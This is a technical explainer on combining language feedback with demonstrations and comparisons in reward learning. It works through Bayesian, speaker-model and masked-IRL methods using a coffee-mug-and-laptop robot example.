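# Combining language feedback with demonstrations and comparisons in reward learning

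## What demonstrations, comparisons and language each tell a reward learner

Reward learning is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants a machine to do from evidence the person supplies, instead of having an engineer write the objective by hand. The output is a reward function, a rule that gives behaviour a higher score the closer it is to what the person wants. A planner, or a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves by trial and error, then looks for behaviour with a high score. Hand-written reward functions go wrong in ways their designers do not foresee. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) give the example of a simulated car that was rewarded for high speed on a highway and learned to spin in circles instead of driving down the road.

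A person can give a reward learner several kinds of feedback. One is a demonstration, which is a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions, such as one complete movement of a robot arm) that shows the wanted behaviour. Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL. The person can also push the arm while it moves, which is a physical correction, or pick the better of two behaviours, which is a comparison. They can also give feedback in words. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that earlier research mostly applied reward learning to each source separately. Combining the sources is worthwhile only if they carry different information about the reward.

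### A weighted sum of features

Much of the robotics work assumes a simple reward. The designer picks some features, which are measurable properties of a trajectory, and the reward is their weighted sum:

R(τ) = w · φ(τ) = w₁φ₁(τ) + w₂φ₂(τ) + …

Here τ is the trajectory, φ(τ) the list of its feature values and w the list of weights. For a robot arm reaching towards a goal, Bıyık and colleagues use the gripper's average distance to the goal, average height above the table and average distance to an obstacle as features. The features are given in advance, so learning the reward means finding w.

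Many weightings explain the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every weight changes no ranking, so Palan and colleagues only consider weight vectors of length one or less. The rest is harmful when circumstances change. Suppose a robot carries a mug of coffee across a desk. The first feature is 1 if the path keeps clear of a laptop and 0 if it does not, and the second is 1 if the path stays near the person and 0 if it does not. Hypothesis A, "avoid the laptop", has weights w = (1,0), and hypothesis B, "stay near the person", has w = (0,1). The person guides the arm along a curve that happens to do both, so its features are (1,1), while the straight path has (0,0). Both hypotheses give the curve a reward of 1 and the straight path a reward of 0. While the desk stays as it is, a robot that learned the wrong hypothesis would still carry the mug correctly.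 Once the person moves to the other side of the laptop, the best path under A can differ from the best path under B.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) show formally in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback in a single environment leaves some ambiguity about the reward. They address this by teaching across several environments with different dynamics.

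### Demonstrations and comparisons as noisy choices

People also make mistakes, especially when they steer a seven-jointed arm from a keyboard. A learner therefore needs a model of how behaviour depends on reward that leaves room for error. The usual one is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(τ | w) = exp(βR(τ)) / Σ exp(βR(τ′))

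The sum runs over every trajectory τ′ that the person could have produced. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, so the choice provides no evidence. As β grows, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give one justification for the formula. It is the maximum-entropy distribution for a person whose choices are, on average, within a fixed margin of the best option, which means it assumes the least beyond that condition. A wider margin means a smaller β.

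The denominator is hard to compute because nobody can list every movement an arm might make. Researchers approximate it in various ways, and Palan and colleagues leave it out for demonstrations. This makes the calculation easy, but a weighting is then scored only on the reward it assigns to the demonstration, regardless of how much it also assigns to the movements the person chose not to make.

In the mug example, with β = 1 and the straight path as the only alternative, the demonstration has probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73, under both A and B. If A and B each had probability 0.5 before the demonstration, they still do after it. Adding the paths (1,0) and (0,1) to the alternatives lowers the demonstration's probability to 0.37 under both, so A and B remain equally probable.

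A comparison is the same model with two options, and in that form it has an older name, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂ | w) = exp(βR(τ₁)) / (exp(βR(τ₁)) + exp(βR(τ₂)))

The probability that the person picks one path over another depends only on the difference in reward between them. A comparison is therefore useful when the competing weightings give different values for that difference, and the program can choose paths for which they do. It shows the person one path that avoids the laptop but stays far from the person, (1,0), and another that passes over the laptop but stays near the person, (0,1). The person picks the first path with probability 0.73 under A and 0.27 under B. The person picks the first, and the belief in A rises from 0.5 to 0.73.

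A comparison question has to be one the person can answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car learning how fast its owner wants it to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles an hour. Asking whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1 would split the range neatly, but no human can answer that. They prove that volume removal, then a leading criterion for choosing questions, even rates a question with two identical trajectories as optimal. They replace it with information gain, which is the program's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty the person would have in giving it. This favours questions that are hard to predict and easy to answer.

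A question with two possible answers yields at most one bit of information. The mug comparison yields far less, about 0.16 bits, because a person with β = 1 picks the worse path more than a quarter of the time. A demonstration can yield more, since it ranks one trajectory above many others at once. Larian and colleagues gave each channel five queries in a small test environment and measured how large a region of weightings remained possible. Demonstrations left the smallest region and emergency stops the largest. With unlimited data, comparisons did better than demonstrations because they can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones, while demonstrations only rank the best behaviour above the rest.

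That analysis assumes the feedback is free of error, which makes demonstrations look more useful than they are. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) observes that people often give robots poor demonstrations, because the robot arm is hard to operate or because of their cognitive limits. Even a skilful demonstration may not show what the person wants. Bıyık and colleagues cite research in which people preferred an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they did.

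### Adding the evidence together

Bayes' rule combines the channels. The belief in a weighting after several pieces of feedback c₁ to cₙ is proportional to the belief beforehand times the probability of each piece under that weighting:

P(w | c₁, …, cₙ) ∝ P(w) · P(c₁ | w) · … · P(cₙ | w)

Jeon and colleagues write the rule for any mixture of channels, each with its own β. The multiplication is valid if the pieces of feedback are conditionally independent given the reward, meaning that the demonstration wouldn't help someone predict the comparison if they already knew what the person wanted. Real feedback will often break this condition. For example, someone who explains a choice they have just made is partly repeating it, so a learner that multiplies in both the choice and the explanation at full strength probably counts some of the evidence twice.

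A sentence enters the product like any other evidence, provided the learner has an estimate of how likely the sentence is under each weighting. Suppose the person says that coffee and laptops should stay apart, and that someone who holds A is nine times as likely to say this as someone who holds B. (The nine is assumed here, but models of how speakers choose their words can supply such ratios.) After the comparison, the odds on A were e to 1, or 2.72 to 1. The remark raises them to 24.5 to 1, a probability of 0.96.

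| Evidence | Likelihood under A divided by likelihood under B | Belief in A afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.50 |
| Demonstration: (1,1) against (0,0) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Comparison: (1,0) preferred to (0,1) | 2.72 | 0.73 |
| Sentence about the laptop | 9 | 0.96 |

With these numbers, the sentence provides slightly more evidence than two further comparisons of the same kind. If it had favoured B by the same factor, the belief in A would have dropped to 0.23. The result depends on the factor of nine, which in turn depends on the kind of sentence.

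### Instructions, descriptions, corrections and reasons

An instruction names an action or a goal, such as "go round the back of the desk". A description gives information about the reward itself, such as "spills on the laptop are what I worry about". *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) formalises the difference with a mushroom-picking task in which colours and textures carry positive or negative value. An instruction is a partial policy. A literal listener picks the named mushroom if it is there and otherwise picks at random. A description such as "blue is worth −2" rules out every set of reward weights in which blue has a different value. In the paper's simulations, instructions did better when the listener had only a few choices to make before the speaker could step in again. Over longer stretches descriptions did better, because they still applied to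 patches of mushrooms that the speaker had never seen. Language can also convey the value of things absent from the scene, such as a poisonous species the listener has yet to meet, which a demonstration in that scene cannot do.

For the mug robot, the instruction to go round the back of the desk may be no better than the original demonstration, because it specifies a path that may score highly under both hypotheses. The description is more useful because it favours one hypothesis over the other.

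A spoken correction is relative to something the robot has just done. In an example from *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), a user tells a robot to move farther from the stove. The paper treats the remark as an implied comparison between the trajectory the user saw and an improved one with more distance from the stove, so the Bradley-Terry model applies directly. Such a remark makes the direction of the wanted change clear, but usually not how far the robot should move.

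A person can give a reason along with a choice, and *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) shows why a learner might need one. A person trains an arm to pick up a box big enough for toys, and every comparison happens to show a large red box against a small blue one. The person always prefers the large box. A learner can fit these answers perfectly by rewarding redness, and it may then reach for a small red box over a large blue one. Colour is a spurious feature here because it accompanies the preferred behaviour in the data but is not why the person prefers it. More comparisons from the same set would only reinforce the mistake, whereas the words "because it picks up the large box" correct it. Hwang and colleagues accept free-form sentences, while *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement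 Learning* (2026) uses a fixed list from which the person can select several reasons at once. The list removes the problem of interpretation but limits people to reasons that the designer thought of.

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) paired 104 human teachers with 104 human learners in a game of collecting coloured shapes, where only the teacher could see what each shape was worth. The teachers could write anything they liked after each round. Evaluative remarks such as "good job" occurred in 63% of rounds, descriptions in 34%, and imperatives about what the learner should have done in 6%. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved. The low share of imperatives may well be particular to this game, where spelling out the best route was harder than naming the valuable shapes.

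The high share of praise makes a reward learner's task harder, because praise refers to the whole preceding trajectory and so to all its features together. "Good job" after the mug's first journey would add nothing to what the learner had inferred about A and B from the demonstration. Language helps most when it singles out a feature, but even then it seldom gives a weight. For example, the remark about coffee and laptops does not specify how long a detour the person would accept. A demonstration of a detour provides some evidence about that.

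### DemPref: a coarse prior, then questions

Later language methods extend DemPref, which Palan and colleagues introduced in 2019 and Bıyık and colleagues developed further. DemPref combines demonstrations and comparisons but doesn't use language. The program begins with all weightings equally likely, then updates on one or more demonstrations with the Boltzmann-rational model to form a rough prior, or starting belief, about the weights. It then generates a pair of trajectories, asks the person to choose between them, updates the belief with the Bradley-Terry model and repeats. In the later version, it stops when answering the best remaining question would take more effort than the information is worth.

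Bıyık and colleagues prove that, if the Boltzmann model holds for the demonstrations, collecting them before asking comparison questions yields at least as much information as asking the questions first. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, but the program can ask more informative questions once it has a rough estimate of the weights. Jeon and colleagues found a similar order in experiments, where a program that picked the most informative type of feedback at each step tended to choose demonstrations early and comparisons later.

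In simulation, DemPref with one demonstration and ten questions matched the accuracy that comparisons alone reached after 30 questions in a driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing task and 20 with a Fetch arm. Three demonstrations were not reliably better than one. On the Fetch arm, where good demonstrations are hard to produce, using three slowed learning because the resulting prior put too much probability on the wrong rewards. The theorem does not rule this out, because it measures information on the assumption that the model of the person is correct.

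Palan and colleagues also had 15 people train a physical Fetch robot, once by IRL with five demonstrations and once by DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions. Participants rated the DemPref robot significantly better at the task (p = 0.02). The IRL robot often did not reach for the goal, because its learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. That error did no visible harm in training, but it severely impaired the robot when the test put the obstacle closer. The mug problem also occurred on this physical robot, and the comparisons in DemPref reduced it.

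Participants did not find DemPref easier to use than IRL. One complained that it was hard to work out what the questions were about, and wished the system would point out, for example, which trajectory avoided collisions better. DemPref could not do this, and it gave participants no way to answer "the first one, because it keeps clear of the box". Neither the demonstration nor the choice includes the person's reason, so any feature that differs between the two trajectories could explain the choice.

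## Turning sentences into evidence about a reward

Treating feedback as a noisy choice requires knowing what else the person could have chosen. For movements, a program can at least sample the alternatives and calculate their rewards. This is harder for sentences, because nobody can list everything a person might have said, and the reward of a sentence depends on what the listener does next. The mug example assumed a factor of nine for the remark about the laptop. To get such a number from real speech, researchers have treated the tone of a remark as a measurement, modelled a speaker who picks from a short list of utterances, or used a language model to score the sentence.

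### Sentiment as a measurement of reward

The 2020 study of people teaching each other to collect coloured shapes does without a list of alternatives. Sumers and colleagues reduce an utterance to its sentiment ζ, a number for how positive the wording is, and a list f that marks the features it concerns. They then assume that the sentiment is a noisy reading of the reward on those features:

ζ = f · w + noise

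This is a linear regression with the weights w as the unknowns. The learner starts with an estimate of 0 for each weight and a standard deviation of 5, and updates both after every utterance.

The contents of f depend on the kind of remark. For praise or criticism, f counts the features of the trajectory the learner has just completed. For a remark such as "Top left would have been better", it counts the features of the objects in that corner. For a description, it marks the features the teacher named. A classifier trained on 685 hand-labelled utterances identifies the kind of remark, and keyword lists match words such as "magenta" to features. An off-the-shelf sentiment program gives the wording a score between −1 and 1, which the researchers multiply by 30.

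One teacher wrote "The light-blue squares are high valued". Its sentiment score was +13, and f has a single entry, for blue squares. With the paper's noise variance of ½, the estimate for blue squares rises from 0 to 12.7 and its standard deviation falls from 5 to 0.7. The estimate is too high, since no object in the game was worth more than 10, but the learner only has to rank the objects. Another teacher wrote "Keep it up excellent", which scored +17. Suppose the learner had just picked up one object of each of three kinds. The estimate for each kind rises to about 16, but the standard deviation only falls to 4.1, because the learner can infer the average value of the three kinds from the praise but not which of them earned it.

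The multiplier of 30 and the variance of ½ came from a grid search, in which the researchers tried many values and kept the best. These constants determine how much a sentence shifts the estimate. With a variance of 25, the remark about blue squares would have moved it only to 6.5. The regression therefore replaces the assumed factor of nine with a tuned one, which may not suit another task or group of speakers.

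The human pairs produced 1,040 messages over ten rounds each. Sumers and colleagues kept all of them, including those from teachers who had misunderstood the task or grown frustrated with a learner who wasn't listening. They built three artificial learners:

- The literal learner applies the regression as described.
- The pragmatic learner adds two rules about how people talk. If a teacher just writes "pink circles", with no sentiment, the program assumes approval (ζ = 15). After every update it also lowers the weights of all the features the teacher did not mention, on the theory that people mention what matters.
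- The neural learner is a small network trained on 388 rounds from the human games to predict the weights directly from the words and the trajectory.

The researchers then paired 148 new people with these programs. The pragmatic learner earned 42.8% of the highest possible score, against 34.7% for the literal one and 35.0% for the network. Human learners had earned 44.3%, but unlike the programs, they had the advantage of seeing their score after each round. The pragmatic rules helped most with descriptions. Given only descriptions from the human games, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2% and the literal one 40.6%.

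The network handled negative descriptions badly, probably because they were rare in its training data. That would be a serious weakness for a robot carrying coffee, since many of the remarks it most needs to understand are warnings. The first pragmatic rule has a similar problem with warnings. It suits a game in which teachers point out valuable objects, but if someone shouted "the laptop!" to warn the mug robot, the rule would treat the laptop as valuable.

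### Modelling what a helpful speaker would choose

The pragmatic rules are rough guesses about why people say one thing and not another. A speaker model, an idea from the Rational Speech Acts framework in cognitive science, makes these guesses explicit. The framework explains how listeners infer more than a sentence's literal meaning. For example, they take "I ate some of the cookies" to mean "not all of them", because someone who had eaten them all would have said so.

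In the mushroom-picking paper of 2022, Sumers and colleagues apply the Boltzmann-rational formula to utterances. A speaker who knows the weights w and sees the current patch of mushrooms s picks utterance u with probability

P(u | w, s) ∝ exp(β · U(u))

U(u) = (1/H) · U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) · U_future(u)

U_present is the reward a literal listener would earn in this patch after hearing u, and U_future is the average reward the same listener would earn in patches the speaker can't see. The horizon H is the number of choices the listener will make before hearing from the speaker again. The model can compute the denominator because the speaker chooses from only 39 utterances: nine instructions, one for each kind of mushroom, and 30 descriptions, each assigning one of five values to one of six features.

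An example shows why the best kind of utterance changes with H. In the paper's world, green adds 2 to a mushroom's value and blue subtracts 2, while spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1. Being red or solid doesn't change the value. Each patch has three different mushrooms. Suppose this patch has a spotted red (worth 1), a spotted blue (−1) and a solid blue (−2). The table gives the average reward per choice, calculated from the formula with the paper's settings for the listener.

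| Utterance | This patch | Average later patch | H = 1 | H = 4 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| "Green is worth +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | −0.67 | 0.79 | 1.08 |

The instruction guarantees the best mushroom now, but only a third of all patches contain a spotted red one. With ten choices ahead, green is the most useful feature to mention, even though this patch contains nothing green. The instruction's advantage at H = 1 is tiny here because, with three mushrooms, a well-chosen description often identifies the best one too. Sumers and colleagues found that the advantage grows with the number of options.

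A pragmatic listener learns from such a speaker by using P(u | w, s) as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. This calculation needs a value for H, which a real listener rarely knows, so in the paper, the listener infers H along with the weights. An instruction suggests that the speaker is concerned with the present patch, so the listener generalises cautiously from it, while a description suggests that the speaker has later patches in mind.

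The researchers tested this on 2,772 utterances from 99 people, who advised imaginary tourists by choosing from drop-down menus. People mostly gave instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions when there were more. A literal listener would have earned an average of 0.79 in future patches. The listener that inferred the horizon earned 0.94, slightly more than the 0.93 of a listener given the true horizon. The gain came mainly from instructions, whose literal meaning leaves the most to infer.

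People departed from the model in one respect. A speaker who cares only about the listener's reward should exaggerate when that helps, for example by saying spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1. Participants regularly preferred the true description, even when the false one would have earned more. Their words are therefore more informative than the model assumes.

The drop-down menu is a bigger limitation. It avoids the problem of listing every possible sentence by not letting people say most of them.

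### CLIPS: scoring free sentences against plans

A language model can supply the missing denominator because it assigns a probability to any string of words, one word at a time, and these probabilities sum to one over all possible strings. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses these probabilities in CLIPS, a system that infers a person's goal from both words and actions. A goal is a simple kind of reward function that gives a reward when the world reaches a desired state.

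CLIPS treats the person as someone who has worked out a plan for two, carries out their own part of it and sometimes puts a piece of it into words. In the main test, a person and an assistant move around a grid to reach one of four gems, often behind locked doors that open with a key of the same colour. The inference runs as follows:

1. The program lists every candidate goal and gives them all equal weight. It pairs each goal with several assumptions about how costly each action is and how reliably the person plans.
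2. For each goal, it searches for the cheapest way that the person and the assistant could reach it together.
3. If the person speaks, the program extracts the noteworthy actions from that plan, such as picking up a key, and forms every short command that could summarise them. The language model has seen 18 examples of commands put into everyday English. It scores how probable the person's actual sentence is as a wording of each command, and the program averages the scores.
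4. The program calculates how probable the person's latest move is under the plan, using the Boltzmann-rational model with costs in place of rewards.
5. It multiplies the goal's weight by both probabilities, rescales the weights so that they sum to one, and repeats the process from step 2 after the next move.

In symbols, where π is the plan for goal g:

P(g | actions, words) ∝ P(g) · Π P(uₜ | sₜ, π) · P(aₜ | sₜ, π)

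The product runs over the time steps t. The full algorithm also includes the probability of each new state and of the decision to speak, but these are the same for every goal. The algorithm leaves out the assistant's own moves, because otherwise an assistant that had stood still so far could take its inactivity as evidence that the person wanted something requiring no help.

In one test problem, the person asks for a red key when there are three. A literal instruction follower can only pick one at random or take the nearest. CLIPS combines the request with the direction the person has been walking, infers that they want the yellow gem, and fetches the key that leads to it. In another problem, the person asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS brings both.

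Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the full system with versions that used only words or only actions, on 30 problems in the gem game and 25 in VirtualHome, a household simulator with tasks such as setting a table.

| Average probability given to the true goal | Gem game | VirtualHome |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Guessing among the four gems would give 0.25, so the actions alone contributed very little in that game, but adding them to the words raised the probability by 0.19. A request may fit the yellow and red gems equally well, while the path fits the yellow and blue gems, so only yellow fits both. The score can't reach 1 because several goals remain possible in some problems. Human judges who saw the same scenes averaged 0.67, and CLIPS's beliefs correlated with theirs at 0.93.

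These gains are probably close to the most that combining the channels can achieve. The researchers wrote the problems themselves and deliberately made many of the instructions ambiguous or incomplete, which is when a second channel helps most. They also tested the resulting assistance only on a simulated person.

CLIPS needs a lot of manual preparation. It starts from a fixed list of four gems or 6 to 12 household tasks, and its designers decided which actions were noteworthy enough to mention. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026), a comparison of methods for recognising what people intend, nevertheless places it in a line of work that increasingly relies on language models instead of hand-specified goals. The speaker in CLIPS also talks only about planned actions. "Can you pass me the red key?" fits that model, but "spills on the laptop are what I worry about" does not, because it describes the reward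 rather than a step in a plan.

A language model can also score descriptions if the prompt gives it a belief to express instead of a plan. *Language and Experience* (2025) does this for an agent that learns a game partly from other players' advice. The agent holds several candidate theories of the game, and the language model LLaMA-3.1-70B estimates how probable the advice would be from a speaker who believed each one. The paper concedes that this is not an accurate model of human speakers and argues that only the relative probabilities matter. That is true, but the relative probabilities also determine how strongly a sentence counts as evidence. If the language model gives a ratio of 90 for the laptop remark when it should be 9, the robot will still favour the right hypothesis, but it will take far too much contrary evidence to change that.

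### When the speaker is not as helpful as the model assumes

The pragmatic rules, the mushroom speaker and CLIPS all assume a speaker who wants to help and knows what the listener needs to hear. A learner that relies on this assumption learns more from each sentence, but makes larger errors when the assumption is false.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies the same gamble with demonstrations. A robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed but not whether walking on the grass is. It sees a person keep to the pavement. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking somewhere is equally likely to take either route, so a robot that started at even odds should now put the chance that grass is forbidden at two in three. A person trying to teach the robot would have walked on the grass if it were allowed, so a robot that expects teaching becomes certain that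 grass is forbidden, which is a bad mistake if the person wasn't thinking about the robot.

They prove that the opposite mistake never costs more. For any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff, the pairings rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. a person who teaches, with a robot that expects teaching
2. a person who teaches, with a literal robot
3. a person who doesn't teach, with a literal robot
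4. a person who doesn't teach, with a robot that expects teaching

The proof assumes that each robot responds optimally to the kind of person it is designed for, and that teaching a literal robot works at least as well as not teaching it. In data from 60 people, the robot designed for teaching did slightly worse than the literal one even when people were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan attribute this to variation in how much people teach.

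Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, found in a simulation that the warning can apply to language. When the speaker was thinking only of the present patch and the listener assumed a longer horizon, the listener overgeneralised and did worse than a literal one. With real participants the harm was smaller. The two listeners in the mushroom experiment that assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 and 0.91, less than the one that inferred it but more than the literal listener's 0.79. Pragmatic inference may be safer with language than with movement, since people usually talk to be understood but often walk just to get somewhere. However, the participants were told to be helpful, and they chose what to say from a menu that the listener knew.

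The assumption that speakers know what the listener lacks has been tested less. People leave out what seems obvious, so someone who tells the mug robot to keep away from the laptop probably won't add that it should not knock over the lamp. A learner that treats every unmentioned feature as less important would wrongly infer that the lamp matters less. The speaker's ignorance may do less harm. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) trained pairs of neural networks to teach each other the values of coloured shapes, and cut the share of possible worlds seen in training from 70% to as little as 5%. Performance suffered less when the networks taught by message than when they taught by demonstration. However, the networks invented their own code, and teacher and student trained together, so the result is weak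 evidence about learning from a person who is confidently mistaken.

Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested whether language models can learn that a particular speaker is unreliable. The models build block structures from the instructions of two speakers, who sometimes leave out a colour or a number. When Pragmatic Pia leaves out a detail, it always matches the previous structure. When Literal Lisa does, it matches in only 4 of 12 cases. A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a clarifying question loses 5. Asking therefore gives a higher expected score whenever the chance of guessing correctly is below 75%, so a builder that had learned how each speaker behaves would always ask about Lisa's incomplete instructions and never about Pia's.

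GPT 5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all reported lower confidence in what they built from Lisa's incomplete instructions. But depending on the model, they either asked both speakers too many questions or guessed when they should have asked. A learner that uses a language model to interpret people probably can't trust it to give less weight to an unreliable speaker without being prompted to.

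The designer can instead treat the speaker's reliability as unknown, as the mushroom listener does with the horizon. *AutoToM* (2025), a system that infers people's mental states with language models, even allows for hostile speakers. In its prompt, an utterance is likely to match the speaker's belief if the speaker wants to help, and to differ from it if the speaker wants to hinder. In the mug example, suppose a person who holds A makes the laptop remark with probability 0.9 and one who holds B makes it with probability 0.1. If there is a 20% chance that the remark has nothing to do with what the person wants, and so has probability 0.5 under both A and B, the probabilities become 0.82 and 0.18. The remark then favors A by a factor of 4.6 instead of nine, and the belief in A after the comparison and the remark is 0.93 instead of 0.96.

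A robot that is still unsure of a person's goal can ask, but CLIPS never does, because it picks the action with the lowest expected cost under its current beliefs and doesn't plan to gather information. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) adds clarifying questions to a cooking assistant. The assistant asks one only when the information it expects to gain justifies the interruption, and it made significantly fewer mistakes than the comparison methods. Asking still depends on the speaker answering properly. Bila and colleagues' benchmark doesn't test incorrect answers, since every speaker, including Lisa, always answered correctly.

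## Using language to choose features and demonstrations to weight them

The speaker models treat a sentence and a demonstration as evidence about the same weights, so the learner has to estimate how likely each sentence is under each weighting. Some robotics methods avoid this calculation by using the person's words to choose which features go into the reward and the demonstrations to set the weight of each feature.

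This uses each channel for what it does well, since the demonstration in the mug example could not single out a feature and the remark about the laptop did not specify a weight.

People can also single out a feature without words, by rearranging the scene. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes an ambiguous scene with a laptop and a cup. None of the models in the paper could learn from corrections to the robot's movement that the laptop mattered, and all of them gave weight to the area where the two objects had started. Moving the laptop away let one of the models learn the right feature. A sentence can do the same without any change to the scene, but only if the learner uses it properly.

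### The sentence as an extra input

The simplest way to use the sentence is to feed it into the reward function along with everything else. Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, did this with a neural network that computes a reward r(o, a, ℓ) from what the agent sees (o), its action (a) and the command (ℓ). A single network covers every task. This is language-conditioned IRL, and its training repeats three steps:

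1. Pick a task, with its command and ten demonstrations.
2. Compute the best behaviour under the current reward for that command.
3. Raise the reward of actions that the demonstrations contain more often than this behaviour does, and lower the reward of actions they contain less often.

The second step requires a complete map of the environment, but only during training. Afterwards an agent can use the reward in a house it has never seen.

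The researchers used 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated houses, with commands such as "go to the fruit bowl" and "move pan to living room". They compared the method with a network that copied the demonstrator's actions directly and with one that learned from the true rewards, which a real robot would not have.

| Success rate | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-conditioned IRL | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
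| Copying actions | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| Learning from the true rewards | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

Learning a reward worked much better than copying actions, because an agent with a reward can plan a new route through a new house. Success still fell by 30 points from the training tasks to the new houses. The network trained on the true rewards also lost 20 points, so much of the drop probably comes from difficulty recognising objects in unfamiliar rooms.

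The inferred rewards also had faults, commonly rewarding the agent for carrying an object to the right place without putting it down. They were noisy too, which had little effect on a planner with a full map but greatly hindered an agent that had to explore. With an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and some extra guidance, agents succeeded in 14.9% of tasks in new houses using the inferred rewards, compared with 57.5% using the network trained on true rewards.

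A network can fit the training data without learning that the word "laptop" refers to the laptop. Suppose someone teaches the mug robot with the sentence "stay away from the laptop" and a few paths that also happen to stay near the person. The network can fit these demonstrations perfectly by rewarding nearness to the person whenever the sentence contains the word "laptop". The sentence then works only as a label for a set of demonstrations. Fu and colleagues reduced this problem by using the same words in many houses with different surroundings. Someone teaching a robot at home would provide far fewer examples.

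### Masked IRL penalises irrelevant influences

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, keep the sentence as an input but also use it to restrict what the reward can depend on. Their robot, a Franka arm, carries a coffee mug past a laptop to a person. The state has 19 numbers: three for the gripper's position, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the table's height.

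The language model GPT-4o receives the instruction and a description of these numbers. It returns a relevance mask m, a list that marks each number with a 1 if it matters to the instruction and a 0 otherwise. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask has ones for the positions of the gripper and the laptop and zeros elsewhere.

During training, the program adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to one number at a time and measures how much the reward changes. If the mask has a 0 for that number, the change counts as an error:

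L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

Here s is a state in the demonstration and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with number j altered. Training minimises this penalty together with the usual IRL loss, which is lower the more probable the demonstrations are under the Boltzmann-rational model:

L = L_IRL + λ · L_mask

The constant λ sets how much the mask counts. Hwang and colleagues used 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot.

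The mug example shows how the penalty breaks a tie. If the state consists of the example's two features, the mask is (1,0) because the person mentioned the laptop. The random amount averages 0.5, so a weight of w₂ on staying near the person adds a penalty of 0.5 · |w₂|. Hypotheses A ("avoid the laptop") and B ("stay near the person") both give the curved path a probability of 0.73, which is an IRL loss of 0.31. With λ = 1, the total loss is 0.31 for A and 0.81 for B, so training favours A. The weight on the laptop feature has no penalty, so the demonstrations determine it.

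We still have to choose how strongly the sentence counts, now by setting λ instead of the factor of nine. If we read the total loss as a negative log probability, a difference of 0.5 means odds of 1.6 to 1 in favour of A. With λ = 10, the odds would be 148 to 1.

A simpler design would delete the irrelevant numbers by setting them to zero, but GPT-4o sometimes gets the mask wrong. If it marks the laptop as irrelevant and the program deletes the laptop's position, no number of demonstrations can bring it back. With a penalty instead, demonstrations can correct the mistake. In the mug example with λ = 1, the mistake adds a penalty of 0.5 when the weight on avoiding the laptop is 1. Suppose the person then demonstrates a detour whose only benefit is to keep clear of the laptop, (1,0) against (0,0). The IRL loss for that demonstration is 0.38 lower with a weight of 1 than with a weight of 0.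 IRL losses add up over demonstrations while the penalty is an average, so two such detours lower the loss by 0.76, which is more than the penalty adds.

### 242 simulated preferences

Hwang and colleagues tested both designs on simulated people. Each person's reward depended on five features: the mug's orientation and its distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. Each feature had a weight of +1, −1 or 0, which gives 242 combinations, excluding the one where every weight is 0. The researchers trained the network on 40 preferences and then fine-tuned it on 30 others. They measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two new trajectories.

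Masked IRL generalised well from as few as five demonstrations per preference. Language-conditioned IRL needed up to 4.7 times as many to match it, and the version that deleted numbers needed up to 33% more. All the methods used the same network, so the difference comes from how they used the mask.

Deletion also beat language-conditioned IRL when the masks were perfect. With GPT-4o's masks, deletion did poorly, especially as demonstrations increased, while Masked IRL kept its advantage. The same network is used for every preference, so correct masks for some instructions can probably also make up for wrong masks on others.

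The instructions always matched the simulated person's preference. These results therefore say nothing about a person who asks for one thing and demonstrates another.

### Working out what "stay away" refers to

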